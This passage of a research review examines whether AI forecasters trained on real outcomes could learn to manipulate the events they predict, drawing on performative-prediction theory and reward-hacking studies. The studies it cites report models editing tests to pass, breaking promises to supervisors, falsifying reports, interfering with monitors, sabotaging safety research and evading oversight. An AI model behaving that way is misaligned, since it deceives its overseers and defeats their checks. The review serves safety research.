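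Boeken and colleagues propose two remedies that need only one forecaster. The first rewards the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small to make a worse action worthwhile, so the designer has to know how much better the best action is than the second best. The designer must also be able to assign a numerical value to each result, and the decision-maker must act on the forecast.

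Their second remedy removes unpredictability from the score. With the Brier score, this leaves only the squared inaccuracy, (*p* − *q*)². In the first example, the forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of 0.0225 and the fixed point has none, so manipulation no longer pays. The designer does not know *q* but can estimate the penalty without bias from several outcomes that followed the same forecast. If a share *s* of *n* such events happened, the estimate is

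(*s* − *p*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)

This requires at least two independent outcomes under the same conditions. A hospital that applies one forecast to many similar patients could collect them, but a single election produces only one outcome.

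## Language models trained on the outcomes of real events

Several research groups train language models to forecast real events, such as elections, prices and sports results, and reward them according to what happened. If people could react to the forecasts during training, the models might learn to influence the events they predict. In the three systems described here, people could not do so, as far as the published descriptions show. Researchers observed other failures, most clearly forecasts that drifted toward 0 or 100 percent.

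### How the training works

In a typical setup, a model receives a question and news from before a chosen date. It reasons in writing and then gives a probability. Once the outcome is known, the developers score the forecast, usually with the negative Brier score, and use that score as the reward for reinforcement learning.

Whether a model can learn to influence events this way depends on when it makes the forecast and who sees it. If the outcome was settled before training began, no forecast can change it. If the outcome is still undecided but the developers keep the forecast private, it cannot affect anyone outside the laboratory. A forecast can influence an event only if people who can affect the event see the forecast, or see someone act on it, in time to react.

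### Training on resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before its scheduled close and gave the model headlines from before that date. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 software-generated questions.

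The test set contained 1,265 later questions. The table gives average Brier scores and calibration errors, and lower is better for both. Calibration error is the typical gap between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
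| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40 percent of the gap between the original model and the market. Part of this improvement came from the extra questions and from combining forecasts, since the best model trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199.

Turtel and colleagues also simulated a one-share bet on every test question. The bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52. Because the bets were hypothetical and the questions had already resolved, the forecasts could not have moved the market's prices or changed the events.

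### Training on open questions

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on events whose outcomes were not yet known. Each evening, their software collected questions from 72 websites and selected 500 whose answers should appear the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F. Three agents, with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, searched the web and gave probabilities. The software stored four forecasts per question from each agent, looked up the outcomes the following evening and updated the models. The reward was again the negative Brier score.

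After eight days, Han and colleagues tested every daily version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved for all three agents. The agents started from different models, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of size.

Han and colleagues do not mention publishing any forecasts, and the agents seem to have had contact with the outside world only through their searches. Even if a forecast had leaked, an agent would probably have learned little about influencing events, because GRPO compared four forecasts that shared one outcome.

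The software discarded questions whose outcomes were not available the next evening, which were 36 percent of questions on average. This could bias the forecasts if some outcomes become available sooner than others. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen, and the software can confirm 36 of those but only 30 of the 60 that do not happen. The event then happened in 55 percent of the remaining questions, so a model can raise its reward by forecasting probabilities that are too high. Han and colleagues do not report whether this occurred.

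The agents could also look up prices on prediction markets, so some of their improvement may come from learning to copy those prices. Han and colleagues leave this question for later study.

### Missing information and misreporting

A forecaster can score badly because it missed relevant evidence or because it assigned the wrong probability given the evidence it had. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ALPHABET* that the avoidable part of the expected loss is the sum of the losses from these two errors.

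Suppose an agent finds the same articles in two equally common situations. Everything published so far would justify a forecast of 80 percent in one situation and 40 percent in the other. The articles alone therefore justify 60 percent, but the agent forecasts 90 percent.

information gap: average of (0.8 − 0.6)² and (0.4 − 0.6)² = 0.04

reporting gap: (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.09

Better searching could remove the 0.04 and better judgment the 0.09.

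Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events. The model forecast each event on several dates, and on each date it could search an archive of news published up to then. Its reward was the negative Brier score, with small penalties for badly formatted answers. Because many questions had more than two options, the researchers used Brier's original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2.

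On 230 later events, training lowered the average score, where lower is better, from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771. The model's top choice was correct 50.5 percent of the time, up from 41.6 percent. On a separate benchmark, FutureX, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the original and trained models had found. They then gave both sets to both models, without search tools.

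| Model making the forecast | Original model's articles | Trained model's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015 and better use of them improved it by about 0.06, roughly four fifths of the total improvement. Without articles, the original model scored 0.801, which is worse than giving every option the same probability. The trained model did better, at 0.765, so much of its training may have taught it to avoid confident guesses.

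Neither gap accounts for the forecaster's influence on the events it predicts. The proof assumes that the forecaster has no such influence, which was true here because the events had already resolved. A forecaster that could influence events could lower its loss by making them more predictable, without closing either gap.

### Why forecasts drift toward 0 and 100 percent

One cause of this drift is that standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues found that a model trained this way put 39.3 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. For example, it gave a probability of 0 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, although it had called the chance "almost zero" in its reasoning. Without the division, 7.9 percent of forecasts were in these ranges.

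Ye and colleagues prove that the division can change the probability that training moves forecasts toward. In the simplest case, the event is yes-or-no and all the forecasts in a group are close together. Without the division, training then raises the forecast in proportion to its distance from 1 when the event happens, and lowers it in proportion to its distance from 0 when the event does not happen. If such events happen 80 percent of the time, the increases and decreases balance at a forecast of 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8.

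The division makes every pull the same size. There are then four equal pulls up for each pull down, whatever the current forecast, so the forecast keeps rising toward 100 percent. This is a fault in the training method and not an exploit of the score, because the drift reduces the model's expected reward. For these events, a forecast of 100 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.20, where lower is better, compared with 0.16 for the honest forecast of 80 percent.

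To test this, Ye and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in the division. The models trained with the division gave steadily worse probabilities as training continued, although their top choices remained about as accurate. In the pair trained on the logarithmic score, the final Brier score was 0.687 without the division and 0.779 with it, which was worse than the untrained model's 0.731. The pair trained on the Brier score showed a similar difference, but part of it arose because 121 of 3,188 answers from the model trained with the division were unusable, compared with 3 from the other model.

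The drift therefore grew with training time. It appeared in models with 14 billion and 106 billion parameters, so greater size did not prevent it. However, nobody has compared several sizes under the same conditions. *Future-as-Label* (2026), which describes a 32-billion-parameter forecaster trained on the logarithmic score, also leaves out the division.

Repeating questions can produce extreme forecasts for another reason. Once a model has learned how a question resolved, its best answer is 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues showed their models each question only once, because on later passes a model "learns the future". Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warn that answers of 0 or 1 probably mean the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly. Learning the outcomes of repeated questions is closer to reward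 hacking, since the model earns more reward during training without getting better at forecasting new events.

### Leaked answers

A model can find outcomes in the news it receives, without having memorized them. Lee and colleagues report that some early studies overestimated forecasting ability because searches returned articles published after the event. Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find test questions whose headlines revealed future information, and removed them. They describe this check only for the test set. If leaks remained in the training data, training would have rewarded the model for spotting answers.

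The choice of questions can also leak information. A question about whether something will happen before a deadline can resolve early as "yes", but usually resolves as "no" only at the deadline. A set of resolved questions may therefore contain too many "yes" answers. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test set by using only questions whose original deadlines had passed.

Training on open questions largely prevents both kinds of leak. None of the three studies measured whether larger models, or models trained for longer, exploit leaked answers more.

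### Unusable answers

A model may learn to avoid forecasting if the penalty for a garbled answer is too small. Han and colleagues gave garbled answers the worst possible reward, as did Ye and colleagues. Turtel and colleagues gave them the worst possible loss, 1, in training and a loss of 0.25 in evaluation, although their description doesn't make it entirely clear whether any training also used 0.25.

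A model can always get a loss of 0.25 by answering 50 percent, so a garbled answer would never beat a cautious one under the milder rule. But it could beat an overconfident one, such as a forecast of 90 percent for an event with a 60 percent chance, which has an expected loss of 0.33. Poorly calibrated forecasters would therefore gain more from this exploit than well-calibrated ones. None of the three studies reports a model that learned to use it.

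Turtel and colleagues found models that switched between English and Chinese or wrote nonsense, especially when trained on large, noisy collections of questions. The Brier score depends only on the final probability, so they added penalties for nonsense, text in other languages and missing explanations. These penalties reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Ye and colleagues point out a much smaller flaw in their version of the logarithmic score. To keep penalties finite, it treats any probability below 0.1 percent as 0.1 percent. A forecaster that believes an outcome has a 0.05 percent chance can then improve its score by reporting zero, but only by about 0.0005.

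### Shortcuts in reasoning

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports an abrupt change late in the training of a Qwen3 model that was rewarded for predicting which of two research ideas would do better. Near step 24,000, the model's answers became very long and its reward dropped sharply. The answers then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to state a choice in the required format, and the reward returned to about its earlier level.

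The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking, but that depends on whether the designer wants reasons people can check. If the goal is only a correct prediction, the model lost little by giving up its reasoning. The change came with longer training, and the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of model size.

A model may also keep writing reasons that have little to do with its forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) warns that rewards based only on outcomes may reinforce shortcuts, because a lucky guess can be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that conclusions that do not follow from an agent's reasoning are particularly hard to detect in forecasting, where nobody yet knows the outcome. Neither source shows that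 training on outcomes taught a forecaster to rationalize a single outcome.

*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) found some improvement in reasoning after outcome training. Its measure of how often the model used an explicit forecasting method rose from 0.25 to 0.96, while its measure of how well the model linked evidence to outcomes rose only from 0.67 to 0.70. The reasoning looked much more like a careful forecaster's, but this does not show that the reasoning determined the model's probability.

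Training can also weaken skills it doesn't use. Ye and colleagues retrained GLM-4.5-Air with an earlier method, OpenForecaster, which provides articles in advance. When they let the retrained model search for itself, it used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its score on the main test worsened from 0.731 to 0.765, though it improved on FutureX. Part of the worse score may come from the answer format, in which the model gave a probability for only one option and the rest was divided equally among the others.

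### No published test of influence

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a trained language-model forecaster could influence the events that determined its reward. This is weak evidence that none exists, because companies may have run such training privately and a published study could have been missed. The existing systems therefore cannot show whether forecasters would learn to exploit their influence, or whether larger ones would do so sooner.

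Some of the questions in these studies would suit such a test. A forecast cannot change the temperature in Dallas, but a politician who saw a forecast of how many times he would say "Ukraine" could easily make it right or wrong. Lee and colleagues call for research on self-fulfilling forecasts, such as an AI system's prediction of a recession that alarms investors and harms the economy.

Research on prediction markets does not yet fill this gap. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a candidate's market price can change how donors, journalists and campaigns behave, which could help or hurt the candidate. But these groups also follow polls and debates, and the paper finds no study that has separated the effect of prices from that of other information.

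### How the forecasters compare with people

A forecast influences people only if they take it seriously, and a good record is one reason to do so. Lee and colleagues report that in the summer of 2024, on a regularly updated test called ForecastBench, expert forecasters had a combined Brier score of 0.096, the public's median forecast scored 0.121, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122. The language models tested then are now far out of date.

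Ye and colleagues compared models with the market more recently, on Polymarket events from March to May 2026. They calculated how much better the market did than each model on the logarithmic score. Converted into probabilities, these gaps mean that the typical market forecast gave the actual outcome about 2.1 times as much probability as the original GLM-4.5-Air did. Training reduced this ratio to about 1.5, close to the 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

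The market still made better forecasts, but it combines the knowledge of many people, so a model that does worse than the market may still do better than most individuals. The models could also read only archived English-language news, and the comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra made better forecasts than the trained model when both read the same articles, but Ye and colleagues did not compare it with the market.

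People may also believe unreliable forecasts. In Naito and Shirado's experiment, supposed AI predictions changed people's choices even though the predictions contained no information about them. Lee and colleagues note that users cannot judge a forecaster's quality from a single probability. An AI forecaster could therefore influence events before its forecasts are as accurate as a market's.

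## What would have to hold for the findings to apply to forecasters

In most of the experiments where learners exploited a flawed score, the exploit was available to them and training rewarded it. As far as the published descriptions show, the language-model forecasters trained so far could not influence the events they predicted, and training did not reward them for doing so.

| Case | What varied | Could the learner reach the exploit? | Did training credit it? | Did a threshold appear? |
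|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' control agents | Mainly network size | Yes | Yes | Sharp falls for four of nine proxies |
| Gao and colleagues' language models | Amount of optimization, size of proxy and policy | Yes | Yes | A peak in optimization, hardly affected by policy size |
| Beigi and colleagues' code model | Training time and model size | Yes | Yes | Yes in training time, unclear in size |
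| Released coding agents | Model and task difficulty | Yes | Unknown | No consistent one |
| Krueger and colleagues' predictors | Training method | Yes | Mainly under selection | Weak sign of one in the recommender |
| Trained language-model forecasters | Training method and data | No | No | Not tested |

For greater capability to make a forecaster manipulative, its forecasts must affect events and it must be able to predict how. Training or selection must reward those effects, the gain in reward must be large enough to learn from, and nothing else can penalize the manipulation. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others. A model that learned to seek reward on other tasks might also start manipulating events even if some of these conditions didn't hold.

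### The forecast must affect the event

Some forecasts clearly affect events. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives the example of the Federal Reserve predicting a recession, which leads businesses to build fewer factories and makes a recession more likely. Other forecasts make the predicted outcome less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give those students extra help. Market odds can have either effect, as *Price as Focal Point* argues.

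The rough estimate of 0.18 from Naito and Shirado's box game may not apply to ordinary forecasts.

The trained forecasters are evidence against this premise, because nobody who could affect the events appears to have seen their forecasts. A system that forecasts thousands of events will probably influence only a small share of them.

### The forecaster must be able to predict its effect

Greater capability should help most here. Beigi and colleagues' code model learned to predict what the tests would accept, well before it began exploiting them. A more capable forecaster may likewise become better at predicting its readers. But readers are harder to predict than a test program, and Levmore notes that it is often hard to know whether a prediction is more likely to fulfill or defeat itself.

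A forecaster that is wrong about the direction of its influence can substantially worsen its expected score. In the linear model of influence, suppose the accurate forecast is 62.5 percent and the influence *b* is 0.3. The best-scoring forecast is then about 72 percent, which improves the expected Brier score by 0.0035. If *b* is instead −0.3, so that higher forecasts make the event less likely, publishing 72 percent worsens the expected score by 0.021, six times the improvement the forecaster expected. If the forecaster considers the two values of *b* equally likely, no forecast has a better expected score than the accurate one.

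A learner under selection doesn't need to predict its effect, since Krueger and colleagues' predictors came across their shortcut by chance.

### Training must credit the effect

This premise has little support in current practice, because the trained forecasters learned from resolved events or from comparisons on a shared outcome. Krueger and colleagues' predictors almost never exploited their influence when trained with ordinary gradient descent.

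Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that even when forecasts affect events, repeated retraining usually finds a stable forecast quickly if people's reactions are smooth enough. Finding the best-scoring forecast is usually much harder, because it requires exploring how the world would respond to every possible model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that efficient methods can find calibrated forecasts however people react, even if a tiny change in the forecast abruptly changes their behavior.

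However, Perdomo also proves that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have the worst possible score. For example, in the linear model with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, the accurate forecast is 50 percent, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. Every other forecast scores better, and a forecast of 0 or 100 percent lowers the score to 0.20. A developer who looked only at average scores would therefore have a reason to switch to a training method that credits the forecaster for influencing the outcome.

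Hudson lists four ways a model could come to manipulate events even if developers never train it through the effects of its forecasts. The model might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Selection might favor models that make events predictable. A model trained on historical data might behave differently once it detects that its forecasts have effects. Or developers might build powerful models without gradient-based training.

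### The gain must be large enough to learn

The code model's exploits worked on every training problem and passed almost all the tests. Manipulating events usually brings much less reward. With an accurate forecast of 62.5 percent and an influence of 0.2, manipulation improves the expected Brier score by about 0.001, compared with the 0.025 improvement that Turtel and colleagues got from training and combining forecasts.

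Outcomes are also noisy. A developer would need about 150,000 resolved questions for each forecast to distinguish the accurate one from the manipulation-optimal one at two standard errors, which is more than any of the trained forecasters learned from. Training can reinforce a tendency before a statistical test could detect its benefit, but noise will often outweigh a gain this small. The average gain is smaller still if forecasts influence only some events.

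Greater capability could make manipulation relatively more attractive, because a more accurate forecaster has less to gain from further accuracy. If a forecaster's probabilities are typically off by 20 points, correcting them would improve its Brier score by about 0.04, far more than the 0.0035 available from manipulation when the influence is 0.3. Once its typical error falls below about six points, it can improve its score more by manipulation than by correcting its remaining errors. This is perhaps the best reason to expect a capability threshold in forecasting, but nobody appears to have tested it.

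### Nothing else may penalize it

A developer can check for manipulation by comparing forecasts with outcomes. With an influence of 0.2 in the same example, the best-scoring forecast is about 67 percent, but the event happens about 63 percent of the time. Detecting this misreporting at two standard errors takes about 840 similar forecasts, compared with 150,000 to detect the resulting improvement in the average score.

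Calibration checks fail when several different forecasts would each be accurate if published. Suppose this is true of forecasts of 30, 60 and 80 percent. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21, 0.24 and 0.16, so a forecaster seeking the best score would publish 80 percent. Its record would show no misreporting, even though it had chosen which of the three forecasts to make accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a scoring rule always favors either the lowest or the highest of such forecasts. This is still true of rules designed to keep forecasts close to accurate.

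### Reward-seeking learned on other tasks

The strongest argument for applying the findings to forecasters is that a general model could learn to seek reward on coding tasks and then do the same when it makes forecasts. It would not have to learn manipulation from forecasting data. It could also estimate a small gain from manipulation by reasoning about its readers, so it would not need thousands of outcomes to discover that gain.

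Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves like one that tries to satisfy its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

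The researchers therefore gave the models false beliefs by training one copy of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader and another party wanted opposite things. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any AI model behaved, so the models had no example to imitate.

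In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late version from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise. In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership was described in the documents as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

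| Version | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, where a model could falsify reports to regulators. They also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in four versions from the same run. The grader's preferences had more influence on later versions, on average across 14 coding tests. The model's behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

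Training that rewarded hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far the models shifted toward the grader's preference on one style choice in short Python tasks. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, the shift was 2 points for the original and 15 for the version trained to hack.

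The o3 result comes from one training run, and the tests were mostly short coding tasks, with none on forecasting. Even in coding, the trend was clear in only two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, because a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack the company's coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Rogero reports large increases in deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

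Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, had less consistent results with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they taught models about three coding exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained the models on tasks where the exploits worked. The table shows results for some of the models that learned to hack. One column gives the rate of misaligned behavior in a test that involves framing a colleague, and the other gives the rate on general questions about alignment.

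| Model and source of the exploits | Framing a colleague | Alignment questions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 18% | 3.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 27% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4% | 1.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, two runs | 65% and 39% | 5.5% and 7.5% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, two runs | 25% and 15% | 1.5% and 1.5% |

Learning to hack led to serious misbehavior on one test but much less on another. The larger Olmo model behaved worse than the smaller one when it learned about the exploits from the prompt but better when it learned about them from documents, so the experiment shows no consistent effect of size. Part of the increase in misalignment for Olmo 7B may not come from hacking, because a comparison model trained without working exploits also became slightly more misaligned.

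A further experiment tested whether models that learn relatively harmless hacks go on to use harmful ones. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 750 invented tasks in which maximizing reward sometimes required minor harm. Its rate of successful hacking rose from 28 to 78 percent on new tasks where hacking required serious harm. A second version's hacking rate rose from 23 to 50 percent on tasks where it had to evade oversight, even though none of its training tasks had any oversight to evade.

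The smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed less of an increase in the first comparison and no significant change in the second. This weakly suggests that hacking generalizes more in more capable models. However, the training and test tasks had the same structure, and every prompt described how the reward would be calculated. The models also learned by copying example answers, not through reinforcement learning.

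These experiments make transfer to forecasting plausible but don't demonstrate it. EleutherAI's Qwen 3 models seemed slow to carry hacks even from one coding problem to another. Khursheed and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks without exploits did not generally teach models to cheat. A reward-seeking model would also have to believe that someone will score its published forecasts, or at least act as if someone will. If it believed scoring ended with training, it would expect no reward for influencing readers.

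### Training that leaves the incentive hidden

The strongest argument against applying the findings is that in most forecasting data, the outcome is fixed before the model makes its forecast. The model can therefore score better only by finding more evidence or using it better, and a more capable model can do both. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to influence events stays hidden, no matter how capable the model is.

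Forecasting differs from the coding experiments because the models in those experiments earned reward by cheating, while a forecaster trained on past events has never earned reward by changing an event.

This argument is convincing for a system that learns only to forecast past events and then forecasts events it cannot affect. It is weaker for a general model that has learned to seek reward, because training on resolved questions can't remove that tendency. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast of a past event scores best. A reward-seeking forecaster and an honest one with the same beliefs would therefore give the same answers and receive the same training, and would differ only once their forecasts began to affect events.

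### Predictors that have never seen their own influence

A forecaster trained on the past might also start taking its influence into account without having learned to seek reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this possibility for language models that learn to predict text. Such a model's forecasts never influenced its historical training data, so training neither rewarded it for considering their effects nor taught it to ignore them. Training therefore leaves open what the model will do when people start reading its forecasts. Its training data probably include many examples of people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, and it might do the same.

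Hubinger and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts a stock's price a year ahead and knows that investors will act on the answer. Its prediction of a decline might cause investors to sell, which would bring the decline about. Investors could recognize what was happening and still sell, because each would be better off selling before the price fell. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model that chose self-fulfilling forecasts would favor highly predictable futures, which are not generally good.

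They consider several remedies but find problems with each.

- **Ask about a world where nobody reads the forecast.** People could commit to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask what would happen in that case. But other AI systems might work out what the forecast would have been and act on it anyway.
- **Ask only about the past.** A forecast cannot change events that have already happened, but a model may not reliably treat the question as one about the past. It could also let its knowledge of its own existence affect its answers.
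- **Train a model to disregard all the consequences of its forecasts.** These consequences are hard to specify, because a forecast can affect readers, other AI systems and even which questions people ask next.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users would probably have to ask about worlds that contain no powerful AI systems. Even so, they are fairly optimistic about predictive models. They argue that prediction is a simple objective, so a model trained to predict is more likely to pursue its training objective than a model trained on any other objective that they know of. They also don't assume that models will generally try to maximize their accuracy.

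Abram Demski had raised similar concerns in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a forecasting system built to be as accurate as possible. The post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* picks out two of the story's themes. The system's predictions can be self-fulfilling, and they can make the world easier to predict.

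In a reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) suggested that such a system might not recognize itself in the world it models. It would treat the machine called Predict-O-Matic as one more object to predict. It would then have no reason to choose a forecast for the effects that forecast would have.

This would rule out deliberate manipulation, but not every self-fulfilling forecast. If the system believes that a famously accurate forecaster is about to predict a bank run and that depositors will believe the prediction, it may predict a run itself without realizing that it is that forecaster. Maxwell made the broader point in the title of a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*.

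Another reply is that ordinary gradient descent does not reward a forecast for making later forecasts easier, which is consistent with Krueger and colleagues' results. But this reply does not apply to training methods that do reward a forecast for its effects, and it is less reassuring about a deployed model that has stopped learning.

### Selection among published forecasters

The choice of which forecasters to keep might reward influence even if training does not. Developers release the versions with the best records, users return to forecasters that seem reliable, and successful traders have more money to move market prices. Hudson lists economic competition as one of the pressures that could favor manipulation. Such competition resembles the population-based training that led Krueger and colleagues' predictors to exploit their influence, but it works much more slowly.

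How much selection rewards influence depends on whether forecasters answer the same questions. When *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.6, a forecaster that announces 100 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.150. Competitors that accurately forecast separate but similar events have a worse expected score of 0.234, so selection strongly favors the manipulator.

Now suppose the competitors forecast the same event and only the manipulator's forecast influences it. A competitor that stays at the fixed point, 62.5 percent, scores 0.178 and still loses. A competitor that notices the announcement and forecasts the resulting probability, 85 percent, scores 0.128 and wins. On a shared leaderboard, manipulation therefore helps a forecaster win only against competitors that fail to anticipate its effect.

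Selection also has to distinguish influence from luck. Levmore makes a similar point about investors, some of whom are probably exceptional but hard to tell from the lucky ones. Suppose 20 equally good forecasters each answer 500 separate questions about events that each have a 62.5 percent chance of happening. The luckiest forecaster will typically score about 0.010 better than average. That is ten times the gain from manipulation when the influence is 0.2, but about an eighth of the gain when it is 0.6.

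The evidence on this route is indirect. Krueger and colleagues' predictors exploited their influence more when selection happened often. Developers usually replace their models after months and retrain them in between, which should weaken the effect. A developer that released many versions, gave each its own customers and frequently kept only the best-scoring ones would come much closer to the conditions in which exploitation appeared.
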